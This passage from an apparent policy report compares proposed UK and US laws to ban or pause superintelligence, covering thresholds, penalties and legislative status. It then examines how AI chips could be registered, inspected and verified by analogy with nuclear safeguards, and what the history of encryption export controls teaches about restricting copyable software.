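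ControlAI's draft would probably not treat the same model as superintelligent, but its developer could still be committing an offence. Leading companies use AI to do a growing share of their own research. If they aim to have AI choose the methods, and no person approves each main stage beforehand, then under the draft they are working on an accelerant. The offence applies where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, or where somebody directs it from outside. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the draft would directly affect a leading developer.

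The university group's run is more than 16,000 times smaller than the lowest numerical threshold, so none of the thresholds would affect it. ControlAI's draft has no such minimum. Its duty to take precautions applies to anyone who develops an AI system, although the burden must be proportionate to the risk. Its ban on accelerants lacks even that qualification. Suppose a student gives a coding agent the goal of finding a better training method and lets it design and run experiments overnight on a small computer. The student has arguably committed an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A judge would take the student's minor role into account, and a prosecutor would probably never bring the case. Still, it would be better to add a minimum amount of compute or an exemption for small experiments than to depend on the prosecutor's good sense.

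The weather supercomputer shows the opposite mistake. The moratorium's definition of an "artificial intelligence data center" covers equipment on a single site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. The facility must also meet one of two further tests:

- People use it to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- It has a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

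Because "or" joins the two tests, a facility that passes the physical one counts as an AI data centre even if it never runs AI. The bill's name and findings show that it was aimed at AI, and a judge might give that some weight, but courts normally follow an explicit definition. El Capitan, the American government's supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling, so the bill appears to forbid upgrading it.

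A physical test makes some sense because an inspector can read a building's power rating from its plans, whereas an owner can lie about the building's purpose or change it a year later. Two servers with eight H100s each need about 20 kilowatts, so the figure for racks is a reasonable sign of AI hardware, but scientific supercomputers look the same from outside. The drafters could have treated the test as a presumption, like the transistor count in American chip rules, and let owners rebut it by accepting inspections.

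Twenty megawatts is also a high limit if the aim is to stop dangerous training. It can power around 14,000 H100s, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in three weeks. The bill therefore depends on the phrase "at scale", which it never defines, to cover smaller sites. It also does not define "upgrading", so an owner who replaced old chips in an existing building could not be sure whether that was legal.

The other texts do not restrict the weather machine, mostly because the American thresholds count only the operations used to train an AI system. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second passes 10^25 in about four months, but operations used for a physical simulation do not count. ControlAI's draft could affect the owner slightly, because if the machine consists mainly of AI chips, the Home Secretary could designate the owner as a supplier of compute and require a register of users.

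### Regulators, penalties and end dates

| Text | Regulator | Heaviest penalty | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft | Home Secretary | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | None |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies | None for the ban; the pause ends when the department has its staff and rules |
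| Data centre moratorium | Energy Department, with Commerce for exports | None | When Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly ends it |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | A fine of at least $1 million a day | Seven years for the testing programme, unless Congress renews it |

ControlAI chose the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, which suits a bill that treats superintelligence as a threat to the state. The Home Secretary could send inspectors into company premises, suspend an activity, and give emergency orders lasting up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no rule. The American Energy Department is a less obvious choice, but its laboratories design nuclear weapons and already do secret work. A wider bill outlined by Sen. Blackburn's office would give the same department a similar testing programme. A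 new department could build more expertise in AI, though hiring would take time, and its head would answer to the president. It would also conflict with principles that all G20 members endorsed at the start of September 2026, which, according to Forkast, advise governments not to create regulators just for AI.

In their summary, Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law is harsher than that, with a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority. ControlAI's life sentence matches the British maximum for making chemical or biological weapons. The comparison with weapons is fair if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters believe, but a developer, unlike someone who builds a nerve agent, might not know what a new model can do.

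For companies, fines linked to turnover are much more serious than fixed ones. The minimum fine under S. 2938 comes to $365 million a year, which a large developer might treat as a cost of doing business unless officials asked for more. Under ControlAI's draft, a company with a turnover of £10 billion could pay £1 billion, plus almost £1.4 million for each day it continued. A corporate death penalty normally means that the government forces a company to dissolve, but that alone would not remove the model, which another firm could buy or steal. ControlAI's draft therefore requires the court, after a conviction, to confiscate the weights, training data, code and hardware, along with every copy, and to destroy whatever investigators do not need. Under the summary of the American ban, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

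The data centre bill gives the Energy Secretary power to demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fine or prison sentence for building despite the moratorium. The government might still get a court order to stop the work, but a developer with enough money could be tempted to build anyway and see whether it does.

The bills also give opponents of regulation some influence over how long the restrictions last. Sanders and Casar's pause ends only when the new department is fully staffed and has clear rules. A president who disliked the department could keep the pause in force by leaving posts empty, or fill them quickly with people who wrote weak rules. The AI companies would want the pause to end, so they would have good reason to lobby for the posts to be filled quickly. Writing a minimum standard for the rules into the law would reduce this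 danger.

The conditions for ending the data centre moratorium go far beyond safety. Congress would have to provide for federal approval of AI products, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. It would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and that they created union jobs. A legislator who cared only about dangerous AI might not want the moratorium to depend on agreement about wages. The conditions would not legally bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

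### Vagueness and overreach

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* called superintelligence a nebulous term, and that vagueness creates a legal problem. The American constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate how dangerous that would be. A law that required them to imagine how a model would do at most human tasks might meet the same objection.

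The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late to act. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* repeats this argument. American antitrust law supports the first point. It makes unreasonable restraints of trade a crime without listing them, and the Supreme Court upheld it against a charge of vagueness in 1913. But courts have had more than a century to explain what is unreasonable, while none has ever ruled on superintelligence. Prosecutors also mostly bring criminal antitrust charges in clear cases such as price-fixing.

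The compute threshold reduces the problem while the pause lasts, because a developer can calculate whether a run will reach 10^25 operations. It helps less with the permanent ban. If better methods let somebody build a very capable model with a tenth of that compute, the developer would need no charter but might still face 20 years in prison under an untested definition. The new department could help by publishing the tests it would use to identify superintelligence and by ruling on doubtful projects in advance. ControlAI's draft has a roughly similar procedure, which would require the Home Secretary to publish the dangers that each precaution addresses, explain how the precaution is supposed to work, and review that explanation at least every six months.

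The most common complaint about overreach is that people would lose benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Roll Call reports that Casar answered this kind of concern by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. Existing models and small new ones could indeed continue, but the pause covers the general-purpose models from which ITIF expects most, and it has no date by which it must end. How much medicine would lose is uncertain, since a company could still train a specialised drug-design model below the threshold.

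Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, objected to the data centre moratorium before Sanders had introduced it. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), he argued that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing down would let China write the rules. Both American bans try to address this. Sanders and Casar would make it national policy to seek international agreements, and the moratorium would block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. The moratorium contains a drafting error, because its definition of an AI data centre applies only to the section on construction and leaves the term undefined in the section on exports.

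Sanders also argues that the companies have already accepted the principle. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to honour these promises. Casar told reporters that no other industry is allowed to set its limits according to its own appetite for risk. This is a strong argument for some outside authority, but it supports a licence at least as well as a permanent ban. That may be why the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the two lawmakers for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach".

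Some people at the companies support the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for the company, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

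### Where the bills stand

None of the four texts is close to becoming law. The Senate sent S. 2938 to its commerce committee on 29 September 2025, the last action listed in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The data centre moratorium went to the same committee on 25 March 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and had described superintelligence as a race that America was winning. All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

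In Britain, ControlAI expected supportive members of Parliament to introduce its draft soon. The government has refused to back a ban and is instead seeking an international agreement it calls the Manchester Compact. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help, because the government controls most of the time for debate.

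## Tracking computers, with lessons from nuclear materials

Officials can enforce a limit on training compute only if they know who has enough chips to exceed it. Nuclear regulators have had to track plutonium and enriched uranium for similar reasons since the 1940s, and many supporters of compute limits want to copy their methods. Under the MIRI draft treaty, governments would register new AI chips at the factory and find those already sold. They would then inspect every large group of chips and check what it was being used for.

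### How many chips matter

The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues count chips as one group if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. So an owner could keep two ordinary servers with eight H100s each unmonitored, but not three in the same building.

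An H100 that runs at half its rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s performs some 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the time needed to reach that limit is

days to reach 10^24 FLOP ≈ 23,000 ÷ number of H100s

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts | Time to 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
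| 770 | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours |

Training with 8-bit numbers would halve these times. Either way, a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

The 16-chip rule gives less protection against further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so the draft lets people use them but forbids anyone to train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about five months without coming under inspection. The weights of the largest models would take up much of the memory on so few chips, which makes training them awkward, but smaller models would fit easily. The draft's technical body could lower the limit to eight H100s, although smaller groups of chips are harder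 to find.

### What nuclear regulators count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, also uses a threshold. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In 1995, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the official figures were about eight times too high for a country with skilled designers.

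For chips, a natural equivalent would be 770 H100s running for a month, but that is only the amount of computing needed to break the draft's limit. The limit is partly a guess and may have to fall as methods improve, while the physics of plutonium stays the same.

American law began with a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the only legal owner of material that could fuel a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies hold such material under licence, so that they could run power stations, and in 1964 Congress let them own it as well. The law calls plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium "special nuclear material". Security rules get stricter as the amount rises, and officials decide whether the strictest apply by adding up the grams:

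uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium + 2.5 × (plutonium + uranium-233)

The formula converts different materials into one unit, much as the H100-equivalent does for chips. A total of 5,000 puts a licensee in the top category, so 2 kilograms of plutonium is enough. Licensees must also report transfers as small as one gram.

To check that nothing has gone missing, inspectors treat a nuclear plant rather like a bank account:

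material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is almost never exactly zero, because nobody can perfectly measure powders and liquids inside pipes. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 1965 American officials could not account for about 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. People still argue about whether somebody stole it or it ended up in waste and equipment. Chips are much easier to account for because they are whole objects with serial numbers, so they can be counted exactly and checked against records.

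The IAEA also sets how soon its inspectors should notice a loss, based on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. The limit is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Monthly chip counts could likewise catch the theft of a few hundred H100s in time, because the stolen chips would need more than a month to reach 10^24 FLOP. Monthly counts would not help against misuse of chips that stayed in place, because a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in an afternoon. The draft therefore requires continuous verification at every large site.

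### How far chips resemble uranium

Nineteen experts compared AI chips to nuclear material in a February 2024 report, which the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* summarises. Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, pointed out that nuclear regulation focuses on an input that is slow, difficult and expensive to make. AI chips fit that description well. A few companies make them in a few places, and each chip, unlike data or an algorithm, has a physical location.

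But the quantities are very different. Most countries have no highly enriched uranium, or only a little for research. One AI company, SpaceXAI, expected to have nearly 1.44 million AI chips in operation after adding 660,000 in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). About one in 1,900 of that number, or 770 H100 chips, could complete a forbidden run in a month, and fewer would be needed if they were faster than an H100.

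Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a government can refuse almost every request for it without blocking much useful work. Most AI chips do harmless work, so refusing requests for them would block far more. A chip doing harmless work can also switch to training a new model within minutes, so inspectors have to learn both how many chips an owner has and what the owner is doing with them.

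Nuclear work leaves physical traces. In 2003 the IAEA took swabs at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges, and found particles of highly enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building. A chip gives off heat while it runs, but afterward nothing on its surface shows whether it was used the previous month to train a model or to forecast the weather. Inspectors who arrived after training had ended would have to rely on records, witnesses or the model's weights, if they could find them.

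### Registering new chips

Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

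Under the draft, monitoring would begin in the factories that make processors and memory. Inspectors would follow both through testing, packaging and assembly into servers, then through sale and delivery to a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, because owners could otherwise report good chips as scrap.

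Arms control offers some precedent for monitoring factories. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stand outside certain former missile plants for thirteen years, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile, and in some cases X-ray it. Inspectors can't learn about the chips inside a lorry by weighing it, so they would need access to the production line, where companies keep some of their most valuable secrets.

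Scher and colleagues would control chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members of the treaty could normally buy chips from one another, since a chip is useful for only a few years. The United States and China would have to approve each sale of equipment, because a country could build a chip industry while it was a member and then withdraw. The two countries could also cap the number of chips made each year to keep anyone from building up a large reserve. Because China's own chip industry is growing, inspectors could not cover world production by watching only TSMC and its suppliers.

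The Cambridge group proposed a less ambitious version, an international registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Each chip could carry a unique identifier. The group warned that this might create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

### Finding chips already sold

A register of new chips would miss the millions already in use. Those chips will soon be a small share of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A hidden group of 770 H100s can do as much whether the world has one million other chips or a hundred million.

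The draft would give each country 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit, move it to a declared site and submit a register listing the chips' type, number, location, connections and, where possible, serial numbers. The country would update the register at least every 90 days. Officials could use sales and financial records, electricity consumption, compulsory reporting, and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

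Officials' chances of finding hidden chips depend on how many are grouped together. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about groups of 1,000, and think that groups below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They are also unsure about groups just large enough to complete a forbidden run in a month. The 16-chip limit is therefore well below the size of group that officials could be confident of finding if somebody wanted to hide it.

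Public information helps track computers whose owners aren't hiding them. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists clusters ranging from 16 chips in Gadi, an Australian research computer, to 200,000 in SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. But many of its figures come from the owners' announcements, so it can't be used to estimate what a secret project might have.

The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows the danger of relying on what owners declare. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites without finding a serious problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had gone on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex inspectors had visited for years.

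Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that other countries had abandoned as inefficient. Few people were looking for it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build a single bomb. Even material the agency had counted correctly was safe only if inspectors would notice its removal in time and other countries would respond.

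The discovery led the agency to start using satellite photographs, intelligence from member states and swabs for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which countries declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors also get access to more places, often at a day's notice or less. The protocol binds only the countries that accept it.

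Chip inspectors would need similar powers from the start, and the draft provides for challenge inspections and rewards for whistle-blowers. Inspectors would also have to watch for old or unusual equipment, as the IAEA failed to do with Iraq's electromagnets. Measuring a group of chips by its total speed helps because it covers older chips and graphics cards if an owner collects enough of them.

### Smuggled chips

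The best current evidence on hidden AI chips comes from American attempts to keep them out of China. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. At the price MIRI gave for H100s, that sum would buy 80,000 chips, about a hundred times the number needed to complete a forbidden training run in a month. Newer chips cost more, so the real number was probably smaller.

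eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that, according to the indictment, a front company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers. Fox News reports that prosecutors also accused the group of using dummy servers and altering labels with a hair dryer. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Super Micro was not a defendant and said it had cooperated, although Gerut (2026) notes that the company had violated export rules before.

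If the allegations are true, officials can't trust a register that only records who ordered a server and what is printed on its label. Someone would have to visit the buyer repeatedly and test the machines. The case also shows that a smuggling operation worth billions of dollars can be discovered, but not how many others have gone undiscovered.

Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The increase suggests that restrictions are making chips scarce in China, but the existence of a black-market price means that smuggling has not stopped. Higher prices and fewer chips may be enough for a country trying to slow a rival, but a safety law has a much harder task, because a few hundred chips in the wrong hands could be too many.

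Smuggled chips would also complicate a later treaty. A company that registered illegally bought chips would be admitting to the purchase, so it might hide them even if it had no interest in superintelligence. An amnesty for owners who registered within the 120 days would probably get more chips registered than a threat of punishment, although it would reward people who had broken the export rules.

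### Licensing and inspecting large sites

The draft would let private owners keep their data centres, but owners with small groups of chips might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A country could not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could cover, and inspectors might need to be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The US government might have to compensate owners if it took their chips.

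A national law could require a licence for any site above the limit, much as American law does for special nuclear material. The applicant would identify its owners and customers, describe the chips and their connections, and accept inspection. Officials would need to check the application in person. In 2007 congressional investigators set up a sham company and obtained a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for instruments containing radioactive material, though the commission never visited the company. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them far more than the commission had approved.

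Permanent inspection is normal in some industries. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that reveal tampering. A limit of 16 H100s would probably cover many more sites than the IAEA monitors, including universities and medium-sized companies. Most owners of small groups of chips would have little to hide, but inspectors would still have to count the chips or pay to move them.

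The IAEA checks random samples, and inspectors can use the same statistics to avoid testing every server at a large site. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers of eight, but the owner has secretly replaced some servers with dummies. If 97 servers are missing, enough for a forbidden run in about a month, inspectors who test 37 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. If only three are missing, just enough to exceed the 16-chip limit, inspectors would have to test 789 for the same chance.

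A regulator could watch for large diversions cheaply, but enforcing the 16-chip limit to the same standard would cost far more. Seals and cameras would reduce the work, since inspectors could test a server once, seal it, and later check only the seal. The test should make the machine do a calculation that a dummy could not finish in time, because a label is weak evidence that the machine is real.

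### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know the chips are in place still have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. They could measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. They could also require the operator to declare every job, then rerun a sample and compare the results. Scher and colleagues say reasonable assurance would probably require several methods together, including inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off.

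A simpler measure is to limit the connections between chips. The chips in a training run constantly exchange corrections to the weights, whereas a model that only answers questions needs much less traffic between chips. Slow cables could therefore make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. Reinforcement learning weakens this distinction, because much of its computing is inference. Inspectors would have to find out whether anybody was using a model's output to change its weights.

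Verification would be even harder if running an existing model were dangerous in itself, for example because the model could do AI research. Inspectors would then need to know what the model was working on, which could mean reading users' requests. In 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly good enough for this to matter, but they warned that verification would become more difficult, and perhaps impossible, if governments waited. Leading companies now use AI for some AI research, so a treaty signed today would probably need some control of inference too.

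Controls built into the chips could replace some of the inspectors. A chip might be unable to connect to more than a set number of others, or stop working unless it regularly received a new permit. The Cambridge group described a "start switch" for risky training runs that would need the consent of several parties, an idea borrowed from nuclear weapons. The draft would allow the executive council to switch chips off remotely if it could not verify that their owner was complying. Owners have good reason to dislike a remote shutoff, since a hostile government or a hacker who got control of it could disable every service that depended on the chips.

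Checking a chip's location is technically easier. A trusted server sends the chip a question that it must answer using a secret key, and measures the delay before the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the owner could have delayed it. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it can't locate a missing one. It also doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

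The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in 2025, would require exporters to fit restricted chips with a way to check their location. In December of that year, Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it, so optional software mainly helps honest owners prove that they still have their chips.

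All these controls depend on keeping secrets inside a machine that belongs to the person under suspicion. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the protected parts of server processors. With those keys, they could forge some of the proofs that Nvidia's own protected mode relied on. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable government acting in secret. A year later, they knew of no significant progress. Adding the controls to existing chips might take another year or two once officials had located them. Until then, the draft relies on inspectors who can physically reach the chips.

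### Chips that customers rent

A company that can't buy chips can often rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance in May that American law already required a licence to export advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, even if the company was elsewhere. The January policy that eased sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 set conditions, including independent testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm. But Chinese companies could use chips in data centres that other companies owned abroad.

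The United States restricted this on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following a presidential order, which could confuse anyone who reads it beside a bill to ban superintelligence.)

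The threshold is a total score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores 15,840 on this scale, which the government also used for its earlier limits on AI chips, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. That is almost exactly the number that could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner needs a licence even if the original sale was legal. Owners of centres that were doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They don't need one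 if the recipient's headquarters or parent is in the United States and they file reports. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

The part of the American rule most useful for a safety law is the requirement that data centres find out who owns and controls their customers. A regulator could extend this duty to every large customer and keep a register of use. The rest of the rule would need more work, because it depends on where a customer comes from and does not limit what an American company may train. It is also based on the size of the computer rather than the total work done. Running at half speed, 758 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which exceeds the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Officials enforcing a limit on training compute would have to add up each customer's use over time and across suppliers.

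### Training spread over many sites

A rule that counted the chips in each building separately would soon be out of date. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that companies are linking data centres in different regions because a single site often can't get enough power and cooling for a cluster of more than 100,000 AI chips. Google, Cisco and Marvell are among those working on the networks. The November rule therefore applies its threshold to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and work as a unified whole. The draft treaty similarly counts chips as one group if they work together, wherever they are.

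Large linked sites are not especially hard to find, since each needs a great deal of electricity and fast connections to the others. Many small groups would be a more serious problem. Forty-eight groups of 16 H100s have about as much computing power as the 770 that could finish a forbidden run in a month, and each group would be legal on its own. Training over ordinary internet connections is more difficult, and it is slower because the chips spend more time waiting for data, but better methods reduce the delay. The draft forbids owners to combine small groups and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales, though it doesn't require them to register every loose chip. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, because each advance would make the 16-chip limit less effective.

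## Restricting software, with lessons from cryptography

Inspectors can count chips because each chip is in only one place at a time, and a stolen chip leaves an empty slot. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original file in place. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Every recipient can easily make more copies, and nobody can recall them all.

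In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then too many people had the weights to stop them spreading. The code that trains models is much smaller than the weights and even easier to pass on.

The United States has already tried to control easily copied software. It restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000, and lawsuits over those restrictions produced much of the American law on whether code counts as speech.

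### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were governments and armies, and American law listed it as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which wanted to keep foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers from hiding their messages from American intelligence.

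A key is a secret number. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 software companies agreed with the National Security Agency (NSA) on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The government's own standard for unclassified data, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys, which take 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work to search.

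| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^20 years |

The table uses the speed of a 1998 machine, but 40-bit keys were too short even before then. Netscape sold its web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and with 40-bit keys to everybody else. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, mostly using idle workstations. Ordinary computers had become too fast for the 40-bit limit to make sense, as had also happened with the speed limits on exported supercomputers.

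The licensing system also assumed that companies shipped encryption as a product. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and it soon reached the internet and other countries. The Customs Service spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then, people all over the world were using PGP.

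Export controls covered code on a floppy disk but not the same code printed on paper. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version to rebuild the program legally. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

### The Clipper chip and the end of the controls

In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, far stronger than exporters could normally use. The government would keep a copy of each chip's unique key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves.

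For this to work, the chip had to send a 128-bit block of data with each conversation, from which the police could recover the conversation's key. The receiving chip decrypted a conversation only if the block passed a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could feed the chip random blocks until one passed. This took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on Blaze's test hardware, which was too slow for a telephone call but practical for email. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the police could not read. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government soon gave up on them.

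Clipper is a warning for anyone who wants to build limits into AI chips. The NSA had some of the best cryptographers in the world, and an outsider still found a way around their design about a year after the government announced it. Foreigners also had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held, and they might feel the same about an AI chip that it could switch off.

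DES was broken next. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

By then the government was already relaxing its restrictions. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Officials dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 they allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

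Export controls never kept strong encryption from foreigners who were determined to get it. They probably did delay its arrival in ordinary products, which helped intelligence agencies somewhat, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. A similar delay would be less useful in preventing dangerous AI, because the law would have to stop the few people trying hardest to build it.

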